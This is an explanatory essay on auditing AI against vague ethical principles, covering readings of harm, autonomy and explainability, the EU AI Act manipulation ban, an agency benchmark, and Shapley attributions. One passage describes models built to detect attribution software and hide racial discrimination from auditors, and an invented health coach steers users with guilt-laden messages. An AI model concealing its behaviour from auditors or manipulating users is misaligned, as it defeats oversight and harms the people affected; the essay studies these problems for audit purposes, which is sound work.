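# Vague Ethical Principles in AI Auditing: Why Companies and External Auditors Read Them Differently

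## What an ethics audit checks, and where two readings can enter

An audit is an independent examination that ends in an opinion. Just as an accountant checks whether a company's books are correct, an auditor of artificial intelligence (AI) checks whether a system, or the organisation behind it, behaves as it should. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. AI auditing borrows much from that tradition, but it is young, and researchers still complain that people use the word "audit" too loosely.

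To judge whether a system works as it should, an auditor compares what she finds with a baseline, which is a law, a technical standard or a set of values fixed beforehand. If she finds that a bank's model turns down 12% of loan applicants, she can't tell whether that is a problem until somebody has said how many refusals, or which ones, would be wrong. Mökander therefore includes a predefined baseline in the definition of auditing. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites a similar definition from the IEEE, a large association of engineers, which describes a software audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, standards, guidelines and the like.

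Auditors can be company employees or outsiders. Internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished versions of a model. Raji and colleagues point out that companies often withhold these from outsiders as trade secrets, so an external auditor may have little more than the system's outputs to examine. But internal auditors lack credibility. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that the public does not regard internal audits as independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. External auditors are not fully independent either, because the company usually pays them. Some outsiders, including academics and journalists, audit a system without the company's cooperation. Mökander calls these audits adversarial. They are meant to expose harm, whereas collaborative audits are meant to provide assurance.

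*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) describes an ethics-based audit as a structured check of whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant ethical principles or norms. The entity may be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system, and the check concerns what it ought to do beyond what the law requires. The auditor may examine the reasons behind a system's decisions, its source code or its effects on people, and preferably all three. In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to assess whether its use of AI in drug development matched its own published ethics principles.

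That last arrangement is fairly common, and it shows the difficulty. Anyone can read the baseline, but an auditor may not be able to tell from it what would count as a pass.

### Five principles and two difficulties

Most of the principles in use come from a small stock. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared six prominent documents, which between them contained 47 principles, and sorted all 47 under five headings:

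- Beneficence: AI should do good, for people and in some versions for the planet.
- Non-maleficence: AI should do no harm, which includes respecting privacy and guarding against misuse.
- Autonomy: people should keep the power to decide, including the power to decide what they hand over to a machine.
- Justice: AI should not discriminate unfairly, and its benefits should reach people widely.
- Explicability: people should be able to understand how a system works and know who answers for it.

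The first four are the classic principles of medical ethics. Floridi and Cowls added explicability because so few people can see how AI works.

The documents agree less than this list suggests, and what they share is mainly a vocabulary. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of guidelines and found that they converged on a somewhat different five principles: transparency (in 73 of the 84), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Freedom and autonomy appeared in only 34, and no principle appeared in all of them. Documents that used the same word often differed over what it meant, why it mattered and what anyone should do about it. Floridi and Cowls, who are more impressed by the overlap, concede that people often use similar terms to mean different things. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From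 What to How*, call the consensus "fragile" for the same reason.

Ratti and Graves (2025) write in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* that principles are usually vague and poorly specified, so a technology company may understand respect for autonomy or explainability differently from external auditors. This specification problem is a practical one for auditors, because when a principle does not define what counts as satisfying it, two competent parties can look at the same facts and reach different verdicts.

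Ratti and Graves then raise a second difficulty, which would remain even if the first went away. Suppose everybody agreed on what autonomy means. An auditor would still have to find it in the system, and they ask "what does one have to point to in the algorithmic system" to show that the principle is there. A program contains weights, code and data. None of these is a piece of autonomy. (Their own proposal is to assess what people are really able to do and be, instead of looking for principles.)

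### From a principle to a verdict

An auditor starts with a principle and adopts a reading of it, an interpretation of what it requires. From the reading she derives a criterion, a condition that the system must meet. She then picks an indicator, something measurable that she takes as a sign that the system meets the criterion, and a threshold, the value at which the indicator is good enough. Finally, she gathers evidence and gives her verdict.

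Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, describes much the same descent in fewer steps, from principles to "mid-level norms" to "low-level requirements". His main point is that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. Each step requires a new value judgement, which needs its own defence. Agreement on principles therefore does not guarantee agreement on requirements. For example, the fact that everyone wants AI to do no harm is not a reason to choose a 5% error rate over a 2% one.

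An invented case shows how much this matters. A health service replaces a telephone line staffed by nurses with an app that advises callers whether to seek emergency care. The principle being checked is non-maleficence. The company tests the app on 1,000 recorded calls from people who turned out to have a real emergency. In 30 of the calls (3%), the app advises staying at home. The nurses made that mistake in 5% of the same calls. The company concludes that the app does no harm, and passes it.

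The external auditor could disagree at any link. Each row below changes one choice and lets the later ones follow from it.

| Link | Company's choice | Auditor's choice | Auditor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Harm means leaving callers worse off than the nurses did | Harm means any injury the company could cheaply have prevented | 12 of the 30 mistakes had a cheap fix: fail |
| Criterion | No more missed emergencies overall than with the nurses | No more missed emergencies of any one type | The app missed 8 of 100 strokes, the nurses 5: fail |
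| Indicator | Share of callers with advice to stay at home | Share with advice to stay at home or to see a family doctor next day | 7% for the app, 6% for the nurses: fail |
| Threshold | 5%, the nurses' rate | 2%, because the app will take far more calls | 3% is too high: fail |
| Evidence | Recorded calls | 1,000 emergencies among people typing into the live app | 6% missed: fail |

The company and the auditor can also disagree at the start of the audit, when choosing the principles, and at the end, when reaching a verdict. If the auditor's list of principles includes privacy and the company's does not, the auditor may fail the app for keeping the recordings. The two may also agree that the app meets the criterion but disagree about whether meeting one criterion is enough for a verdict on the whole principle.

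In the first four rows, the company and the auditor could agree on all the figures and still disagree. Neither has made a mistake about the app, and more testing would not resolve the disagreement. In the evidence row, they disagree about which facts to collect, but once they had both sets they could at least discuss which resembled real use. Both could also pass the app for unrelated reasons, so a shared verdict is weak evidence that they read the principle the same way.

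The chain also partly answers the second difficulty. The people in this example point to 30 bad pieces of advice rather than to non-maleficence inside the app, and a series of human choices connects that advice to the principle. Mökander and colleagues are more hopeful, and think an ethics-based audit can identify and make visible whichever values are embedded in a system. Perhaps an auditor can do this in the sense of discovering what a system favours, but an auditor who discovers that the app favours sending people home still has to determine whether it respects a principle. Mittelstadt notes that even with methods for designing values into technology, it is hard to show how far the finished product reflects them.

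### Four sources of divergence

When competent people read the same principle differently, the usual explanation is that it is "vague", but that word covers several problems that call for different treatment. In *Seeing sense*, Durant finds vagueness, multiple meanings and contestability in the most general words of the law. AI audits add a fourth source of disagreement, conflict between principles, which can arise even when every word is clear.

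A term is vague in the strict sense when it has no sharp boundary. "Harm" is vague in this way when the harm is a delay. A heart patient who reaches hospital five hours late because of the app has plainly been harmed, while one who arrives a minute late has suffered no real harm. No amount of study will reveal the exact minute in between at which delay becomes harm, though the parties can always agree on a limit, such as twenty minutes. The limit will be somewhat arbitrary, but that is tolerable as long as they set it before they know which side of it the app falls on.

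A word is ambiguous when it has more than one sense. Floridi and Cowls deliberately give "explicability" two senses: an answer to "how does it work?" and an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?". A company that publishes a thorough technical description has dealt with the first question, but an auditor looking for a named person who answers for the system's decisions will not find one. The company and the auditor may not really disagree, and to clear up the confusion, somebody only has to say which sense is meant, or that both are.

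Contested concepts are harder. Mittelstadt takes the idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie's 1955 essay on "essentially contested concepts", for which the argument over proper use is part of the concept itself. Fairness is the standard example. One person thinks a hiring system is fair if it holds every applicant to the same test, and another thinks it is fair only if it makes up for past exclusion. Each understands how the other uses the word but believes the other is wrong about fairness. A definition in the audit contract will produce a verdict, but the losing side will reasonably reply that the contract defines fairness badly. Some mathematical definitions of fairness are also incompatible with one another, and *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) treats the choice among them as a political question that no audit method can answer.

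Finally, principles conflict. Jobin and colleagues give the example of training data. Guidelines recommend larger and more diverse datasets to remove bias, but to protect privacy and autonomy they also recommend giving people more control over their data, which will tend to make datasets smaller. A company and an auditor could agree on what fairness and privacy mean and still disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. To settle this, they would need a ranking of principles, and Mittelstadt observes that no universally accepted one exists.

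Real disputes mix these causes. It still helps to identify the main one, because a numerical threshold removes vagueness but does almost nothing to settle disagreement over what a contested concept means.

### Why the drafting is loose

Drafters have reasons to keep the wording loose despite the trouble it causes. The plainest is that loose wording is easier to agree on. Private companies and government agencies issued similar numbers of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, and the other issuers included professional bodies, charities and a trade union federation. Mittelstadt argues that such a wide range of interests necessarily pushes the search for common values towards abstraction. Far more organisations would sign a statement that "AI should be fair" than would sign a specific numerical test of fairness.

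Vague wording also stays useful for longer. "Do no harm" applies to a surgical robot as well as a telephone advice line, while a rule written for advice lines would be little help with the robot. Legislators rely on this too. The linguist Anesa, writing about a European directive on environmental assessment, treats vagueness as inherent in legal language and not as a threat to the rule of law. Verma and colleagues describe explainability as a key principle of the European Union's AI Act and note that the Act does not specify how to achieve it for an audit. They see some benefit in this gap because it leaves room to try out methods before anyone makes one compulsory.

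Mittelstadt accepts part of this. He writes that ambiguity at best lets people specify requirements to suit the context, and at worst hides disagreements of principle, which developers then settle by themselves as they see fit. He compares AI with medicine, where ethics rests on four principles just as abstract as those for AI. But medicine also has ethics committees, licensing boards, malpractice law and a long record of decided cases, which turn "respect autonomy" into something a doctor can follow or break. AI development had nothing comparable when he wrote, so his objection is best understood as an objection to loose principles without such institutions and law to support them. Laws such as the AI Act have since supplied some of what he wanted, though evidently not a settled meaning for every term.

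*Ethics of AI* (Khan, Badshah and colleagues, 2021), a review of 27 studies, also named vague principles and a lack of ethical knowledge as significant obstacles to putting AI ethics into practice. The review shows that researchers keep reporting the problem, but not how often it has caused an audit to go wrong.

The best defence of openness rests on pluralism. People in different countries and professions hold different values, many of them reasonable, and a single worldwide definition of fairness or dignity would impose some people's values on everyone else. Jobin and colleagues want more harmonisation, but not if it means "obliterating cultural and moral pluralism". Mökander and colleagues see it as an advantage of ethics-based auditing that organisations can choose which principles to adopt and adapt them to their sector and region. They think announcing the choice and justifying it in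 public matters more than which definition of fairness an organisation picks.

This is a good argument for letting a hospital in Oslo and a bank in Singapore work with different readings, but it doesn't support a hospital that has not chosen a reading by the time the auditor arrives. An audit needs a single baseline for the system at the time it is audited. That is compatible with the many baselines pluralism requires, provided somebody chooses which one applies, and Mökander and colleagues plainly intend that somebody should.

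### Honest and convenient readings

The disagreements described so far have been sincere, and Mittelstadt insists that people can rationally and genuinely hold conflicting interpretations of these concepts. But the same vagueness also lets a company look at its results and adopt whichever reading they satisfy. Mökander and colleagues use the term "ethics shopping" for mixing and matching principles from different sources to justify what one was already doing. They distinguish it from "bluewashing", which is making unsubstantiated claims in order to look more ethical than one is. An auditor can expose bluewashing by asking for evidence, but ethics shopping is harder to catch because the company has evidence that does satisfy its chosen reading.

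Organisations seem to read ethical principles in ways that match their interests. In the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues studied, private companies mostly proposed technical solutions for achieving transparency, while data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits. Companies also wrote about discrimination much less than about fairness and bias, and when they discussed who should benefit from AI, they tended to mention customers. None of this proves bad faith. An engineer who works on technical fixes may sincerely think of transparency as a technical matter. We would expect the same pattern whether people sincerely read the principles differently because of their jobs or chose the readings that suited them.

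The history of a reading is more informative than its content, which will rarely decide between the two. "No worse than the nurses" is a respectable interpretation of doing no harm, whoever proposes it and for whatever reason. But if the company wrote down the nurses' 5% as its limit before anyone had tested the app, it risked failing, whereas if it chose that comparison after seeing the 3%, it already knew the app would pass. One can also check whether the company sticks to its reading when that reading counts against it, for instance when a later version of the app misses 6%.

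The same questions apply to the auditor. One who hopes for next year's contract has a motive to find the lenient reading persuasive, and one who set out to expose harm has a motive to prefer the strict one. An auditor who decides on a 2% limit after seeing the 3% figure has also chosen a reading to get the result they wanted.

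## Three readings of respect for autonomy

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for self-rule and first described self-governing city-states. AI ethics took the principle of respect for autonomy from medicine. The standard medical account is *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter in the biomedical ethics textbook by the philosophers Beauchamp and Childress. Under this account, a particular choice is autonomous if the chooser acts intentionally, understands what she is doing, and is free of influences that control her.

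One reading of respect for autonomy focuses on people's choices, because people who are capable of making an autonomous choice sometimes fail to make one. A patient who signs a consent form without reading it could have decided about the procedure, but she doesn't know what it is, so at most she has decided to trust her doctor.

An act is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and hardly anyone has either in full. Beauchamp and Childress therefore ask only for a substantial amount of both, and they want people to set the cutoff for each decision, so it may differ between having surgery and choosing a university. They also think the principle imposes a duty to leave other people's choices free of controlling constraints, and a duty to disclose information, check that people understand it and help them decide. The principle still "needs specification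 in particular contexts", they write, before it can guide conduct.

### Consent, control and steering

Autonomy has been specified in several ways for AI. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) notes that European regulations often use the word "autonomy" without an agreed, precise definition beyond the idea that it involves self-determination. To assess self-determination, an auditor can check whether people consent to a system, whether they control it, or whether it steers them.

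On the consent reading, a system respects autonomy if the people it affects have agreed to it and can withdraw. The evidence consists of notices, logs of who tapped "I agree", and a working opt-out. This evidence is easy to collect and count, but its weakness has long been known in medicine. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish two meanings of "informed consent". It can mean that a person has autonomously authorised something, or that an institution has obtained an agreement that satisfies its rules. Either can occur without the other. In one of their examples, a well-informed woman of nineteen agrees to give her twin a kidney, in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent does not count under the rules. Conversely, a patient who signs a form without reading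 it may satisfy the rules without autonomously authorising anything. Rules about consent mostly govern the behaviour of the person who asks for it, which Faden and Beauchamp observe is easier for institutions to monitor. A consent log is therefore good evidence that a company followed a procedure, but much weaker evidence that anyone understood what they were agreeing to.

On the control reading, a system respects autonomy if people can supervise it, overrule it and switch it off. An auditor would try the override, watch a shutdown drill and check whether the supervisors have the time and authority to intervene. The 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group put respect for autonomy first among their four principles and translate it into a requirement for human agency and oversight. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue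 for assessing AI applications, has a similar category, "autonomy and control", which includes supervising an application, intervening in it and switching off all or part of it. The reading remains common. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026), for example, also groups oversight and keeping a human in the loop under autonomy. But it matters who has control, because a hospital that lets a nurse overrule its AI system, but not the patient, keeps a human in control without giving the patient any more say.

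On the steering reading, a system respects autonomy if it leaves people's decisions their own, which means it does not manipulate or deceive them, make them dependent, or hide the alternatives. The same 2019 guidelines also object to AI that unjustifiably coerces, deceives or manipulates people. The evidence is harder to get, because an auditor might have to run an experiment that compares what people decide with and without the suspected influence, or follow users for months to see whether they become dependent. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports that discussions of autonomy in AI commonly concern online manipulation, and then gives informed consent as a way to put autonomy into practice. An auditor who did the same would be concerned about steering but would collect evidence about consent.

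In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2023) separates two dimensions of autonomy, authenticity and agency, and argues that governance has to take account of both. A person has authenticity if her beliefs, values and reasons are her own, and agency if she can act on them, which requires some real options. Steering mainly threatens authenticity, and a missing override mainly threatens agency. Consent does not fit neatly under either, because it is something a person does with her autonomy. An auditor can treat it as evidence of her authenticity or agency only if she understood the proposal and could have refused.

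### A health coach that passes and fails

In an invented case, an insurer offers its customers an AI health coach that sets exercise goals, sends reminders and learns which messages get each user to exercise. A notice at sign-up explains all this. Of 40,000 users, 39,200 (98%) tapped "I agree". Users can reject any goal with one tap, and a nurse can switch the coach off for any user. The external auditor tests both controls 50 times each, and they work every time.

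She then questions 400 users. Only 88 (22%) know that the coach picks its messages based on what has worked on them before. A setting turns this off, but it is five screens deep, and 36 of the 400 (9%) find it within three minutes.

Finally, the auditor and the insurer run an experiment on 2,000 users who have told the coach they want a day off. The coach sends 1,000 of them a plain acknowledgement, and 350 exercise anyway. It sends the other 1,000 its usual tailored messages, many of which play on guilt, and 640 exercise.

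| Reading | Criterion | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, as recorded | At least 95% of users agreed, and an opt-out exists | 98% agreed, and there is an opt-out | Pass |
| Consent, as understood | Most users know what they agreed to and can find the opt-out | 22% know, and 9% find it | Fail |
| Control | Users can refuse any goal, and staff can stop the coach | Both functions worked in all 50 trials | Pass |
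| Freedom from steering | Tailored messages make users no less likely to take the day off they wanted | 36% take it with tailored messages, 65% without | Fail |

The insurer has reason to prefer recorded consent and control. It already keeps the logs, it can repair a broken override in an afternoon, and neither criterion applies to the tailored messages, which make the product work. An external auditor without access to the insurer's records can still interview users and try the app herself, so she has reason to assess understanding and steering. But if she expects to defend her verdict in court, she may prefer to rely on 39,200 time-stamped taps than to argue about whether a message plays on guilt.

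The insurer can reply that people sign up for a coach because they want to be pushed, and some theories of autonomy support this defence. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whose view Beauchamp and Childress discuss, defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order values. If a user feels like resting today but, on reflection, wants to be someone who exercises, a coach that gets her off the sofa could be helping her do what she autonomously wants. Beauchamp and Childress think this kind of theory demands too much, because people choose snacks autonomously without ever reflecting on their desire for them. On their account, the user's wish for a day off already deserves respect, provided she understands it and nobody is controlling her.

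Given these figures, the defence fails on either theory. A user can't endorse methods she doesn't know, and 78% of those questioned did not know how the coach picked its messages. If nearly all of them had known and could easily have turned the tailoring off, the insurer would have a good case that the pushing was part of what they chose.

### The European ban on manipulation

The closest thing to a legal test for steering is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which bans some manipulative AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

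1. Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and people decide as they otherwise would not have.
4. The result causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

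A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can break the ban without intending to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The Commission gives the example of a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, but they are the most detailed official account of what the ban means.

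The invented coach comes close to meeting all four conditions. Its guilt-laden messages arguably exploit psychological vulnerabilities, which the Commission treats as typical of manipulation. The buried opt-out could also count against the insurer. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission recognises that dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick or wear down users, can be manipulative or deceptive techniques. The experiment is strong evidence that some users did things they otherwise would not have done. The Commission also thinks people need some knowledge of how the system may affect their behaviour to make an informed decision, and most users lacked that knowledge.

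But the coach has not hurt anyone, and the ban applies only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban covers this chatbot if the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack or another serious health problem. The Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

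An auditor who adopts the steering reading could well fail the anti-smoking chatbot, because it influences people in ways they can't perceive. Its good purpose is a reason to tolerate that, but doesn't make it respectful of autonomy. So a company that shows its product is outside the ban has not shown that the product respects autonomy. It may only have shown that the manipulation is not very harmful. A harm threshold is sensible for a ban that carries such heavy fines and that the Commission itself wants authorities to interpret narrowly, but it would be a poor criterion for an ethics audit.

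The legal wording also introduces new vague terms, such as "appreciably" and "significant". The Commission narrows "significant" by telling authorities to consider how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, and how vulnerable the people affected are. Bruises normally fall below the threshold, fatalities meet it, and anything in between requires a judgement on the individual case. An insurer and an auditor could therefore still disagree about a series of knee strains.

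The Commission accepts an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach people a foreign language, provided the app operates transparently and users make a free and informed choice to use it. Consent can thus make an otherwise manipulative influence acceptable, but only if it is properly informed, which a tap on an unread notice is not.

### Scoring how assistants treat people's choices

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure directly how well AI chat assistants support human agency, an idea related to autonomy. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment. The test covers six behaviours that the researchers think support agency. For each behaviour, an AI model wrote candidate messages from imaginary users, and the researchers used automated methods to select 500 of them. A second AI model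 grades an assistant's replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault on a list. For example, an assistant loses seven points if it gives the answer to a student who asked for guidance without the answer.

The averages below cover 25 models released up to August 2025.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
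| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement without asking about it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for help in working something out, without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship with the assistant | 33.0% |
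| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out a crucial piece of information | 24.2% |

A developer's models could do well on one behaviour and badly on another. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, where they averaged 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. An auditor who cared mostly about value manipulation could therefore rank the developers differently from one who looked at the overall score. New versions of a model can also do much worse than old ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

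In a smaller study, Sturgeon and colleagues tested nine models from 2026 under different standing instructions, the kind a company gives a model before any user arrives. With no such instructions, two Claude models scored 71% and 73%, while the other seven scored between 31% and 44%. Every model scored higher when told to support users' autonomy than when told to follow requests directly and efficiently. The difference ranged from 6.5 to 21.1 percentage points, and for deferring important decisions it averaged 30. The researchers acknowledge that some of this difference comes from models doing what they were told, because the autonomy instruction names several of the behaviours they grade. An insurer that builds a coach on one of these models writes its own standing instructions, so the auditor needs to test the finished coach with those instructions in place.

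People did not agree closely on the grades. When 468 people assessed 900 replies, agreement between individual people and the average of the others was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The AI grader's agreement with the average person was higher, at 0.58. That makes the AI grader a reasonable stand-in for an average judge, but it doesn't show that the list of faults captures what agency is. The researchers warn against treating the scores as an objective measure or a target.

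The benchmark omits some things that matter a great deal for an audit. Each test is a single exchange, so it can't detect dependence that might build up over months with a health coach. The tests of value manipulation deliberately use strange values, such as a love of palindromes, to avoid triggering the models' safety training, so an assistant that passes them might still nudge people on diet or religion. The researchers also dropped a planned test of whether assistants follow tedious but harmless instructions, because they found it hard to automate realistically. This omission matters because doing what a person asks, without demanding reasons, is one of the plainest ways to respect their autonomy.

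Scoring single replies is also open to a philosophical objection. Walker, in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, argues that medical ethics should respect the autonomous person and stop focusing on individual choices. An auditor who accepted this would learn little from one reply, or from one tap on "I agree", and would want to know whether users still direct their own lives after a year with the coach.

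### Rivals or parts of one idea

The three readings usually describe parts of one idea. Beauchamp and Childress's conditions include both understanding, which consent needs, and freedom from controlling influence. Control over a system lets a person act on what she has decided. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) combines several of these elements in a structured argument that a system is ethically acceptable. The overall claim is that using the system places no undue constraint on the autonomy of anyone at risk. Constraints on people's rational control over the system and constraints on their physical control are then addressed separately. Someone still has to define "undue", but a company using this structure could not answer a question about users' understanding by showing that they can turn the system off.

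The parts also depend on one another. The coach's users can reject any goal with one tap, but that protects them less if they already feel too guilty to want to. An assistant that never manipulates people would still fail to respect their autonomy if they couldn't stop using it. If each part is necessary, all four verdicts in the table can be correct even though the coach fails overall. The readings conflict when the insurer treats recorded consent or a working override as all that autonomy requires.

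One conflict remains even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a well-informed user asks the coach to decide whether she should have knee surgery and says she will do whatever it tells her. Under the benchmark, the coach would lose points for deciding, because the user should be the source of her own actions. But Faden and Beauchamp say a patient can autonomously authorise a doctor to make all the decisions about her treatment. On their account, the coach might respect her autonomy by deciding for her and override it by refusing.

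To settle this, the insurer and the auditor would have to agree on whether people may hand over a decision of this size, and to what. More interviews would not help, since the user already understands what she is asking for. Sturgeon and colleagues answer the question by assuming that people should not rely on present-day assistants for consequential decisions after a brief exchange. That assumption is mostly a judgement about how good the assistants are, so it may need revising as they improve.

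## Two readings of explainability

Unlike respect for autonomy, an explanation is usually a document or a picture that an auditor can look at. But the auditor and the company may still disagree about whom the explanation is for.

On the technical reading, a system is explainable if engineers can describe how it turns inputs into outputs. On the contestability reading, it is explainable if the people it affects can get reasons that let them understand and challenge its decisions. Floridi and Cowls's question "how does it work?" fits both readings because it doesn't specify who is asking.

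The two readings call for different evidence. In a hypothetical case, a lender uses a model to refuse loans. The lender's audit file contains forty pages of documentation on the training data, the type of model and its error rates. For each refused applicant, the file also includes a feature attribution, which divides the model's output among its inputs. The lender plots each attribution as a bar chart and copies the chart into the refusal letter.

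An engineer could use this material to find a bug. To test whether applicants could find one, the external auditor gives 200 volunteers the applicant's file and a refusal letter containing the chart. Each file contains a mistake she planted, a missed payment that belongs to somebody else, which caused the refusal. Of these volunteers, 46 (23%) find the mistake. She then gives another 200 a letter that replaces the chart with two sentences: "Our records show a missed payment in March. Without it, we would have approved the loan." In this group, 164 (82%) find the mistake.

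The lender passes under the technical reading and fails under the contestability reading, and it could fix the failure without changing the model. But the auditor's test only measures whether people can use the reason they are given, and they can use a false reason as easily as a true one. She knew the real reason for these refusals because she had planted it. For ordinary refusals, she would need technical evidence about what the model did, and that evidence is less reliable than a bar chart makes it look.

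### How Shapley values divide a result

A popular kind of feature attribution uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Suppose Ana earns €100 a night playing alone, Ben earns €40 alone, and together they earn €200. If Ana is on stage first, she brings in €100 and Ben adds €100. If Ben is first, he brings in €40 and Ana adds €160. The Shapley value is each player's average contribution over all possible orders, so Ana gets €130 and Ben gets €70. The shares always add up to the total, and a player who never adds anything gets nothing.

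For a model, the players are the inputs, and they share the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output. Calculating the shares requires knowing what the model would output with only some of the inputs. Most models will not run with an input missing, so the software repeatedly fills the gap with values from other people's data and averages the outputs.

The method can draw the missing value from everybody, regardless of the known inputs, which varies the inputs independently. Or it can draw only from people who match this person on the known inputs, which preserves the correlations in the data.

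### The same person with two attributions

Suppose a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, and its output is f = x1. The code never uses x2, but in the data x2 always equals x1, and both average 0. A person with x1 = 2 therefore also has x2 = 2, and her output is 2. The average output is 0, which leaves a difference of 2 to divide between the inputs.

| Known inputs | Average output, inputs varied independently | Average output, correlation respected |
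|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 2 | 2 |
| x2 only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The methods differ only when x2 alone is known. If the software draws x1 from everyone, the outputs average 0. If it draws x1 only from people whose x2 is 2, the outputs average 2, because all of those people also have x1 = 2.

The shares are calculated as they were for the musicians. If the calculation varies the inputs independently, x1 adds 2 and x2 adds nothing, whichever comes first, so their shares are 2 and 0. If it preserves the correlation between them, the input that comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets the average of 2 and 0, which is 1.

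Now let x1 be a score for missed payments and x2 a score for the applicant's neighbourhood. The lender says the neighbourhood played no part in the decision, and the auditor says it accounts for half. Both calculated Shapley values correctly for the same applicant, using the same model and data. Real inputs are rarely as closely tied as x1 and x2, but many are correlated.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right version depends on what one wants to know. Varying inputs independently suits questions about the model, such as which input would change the output if altered, while respecting the correlation suits questions about the data, such as which inputs carry information about the result. On that view, the lender has the better account of the calculation, and it would be odd to tell an applicant that half her refusal came from a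 number the code never uses. But the auditor has noticed that nobody from a low-scoring neighbourhood gets a high output, which the lender's chart doesn't show.

Another weakness of the lender's version is that it varies the inputs independently, so the software must run the model on people with x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, who don't exist. This does no harm here, but a complicated model could give almost any output for combinations that were not in its training data.

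A feature's share also depends on the comparison group. The calculation above compares the applicant with everybody. If the lender compares her only with approved applicants, and their x1 averages 3, independent variation gives x1 a share of 2 − 3 = −1, so the same missed-payment score now counts against her. An audit contract that requires only "Shapley values for every decision" therefore lets the company choose both the method and the comparison group.

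### Explanations that disagree or mislead

Shapley values are only one family of attribution methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on tables, text and images. They found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction. They also interviewed data scientists, most of whom had run into such disagreements at work. The data scientists had no principled way of settling them, and some used the method they liked best.

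The same method can give different answers depending on how the data is prepared. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values. They showed that ordinary choices, such as recording age in bands instead of years, can change how important an input appears. A company might make these choices for practical reasons or to hide discrimination, and the resulting chart of input importance would look the same either way.

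Deliberate deception can go further. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that check whether an input looks like a real person or one invented by attribution software such as SHAP or LIME, another popular method that works by altering inputs. The models discriminate by race when the person looks real and use harmless grounds when the person looks invented, so the harmless grounds appear in the chart. An auditor who receives only the charts would pass such a model, but one who can run it on real records, changing only race, has a good chance of catching it.

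*Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) warns that developers may pick whichever tool fits the most convenient understanding of a principle, and that some explanations obscure injustice when they should reveal it. Because several methods are defensible, an auditor who sees one chart cannot tell whether the company also tried others. She can ask for the results of every method it tried and, if she has access to the model, calculate her own.

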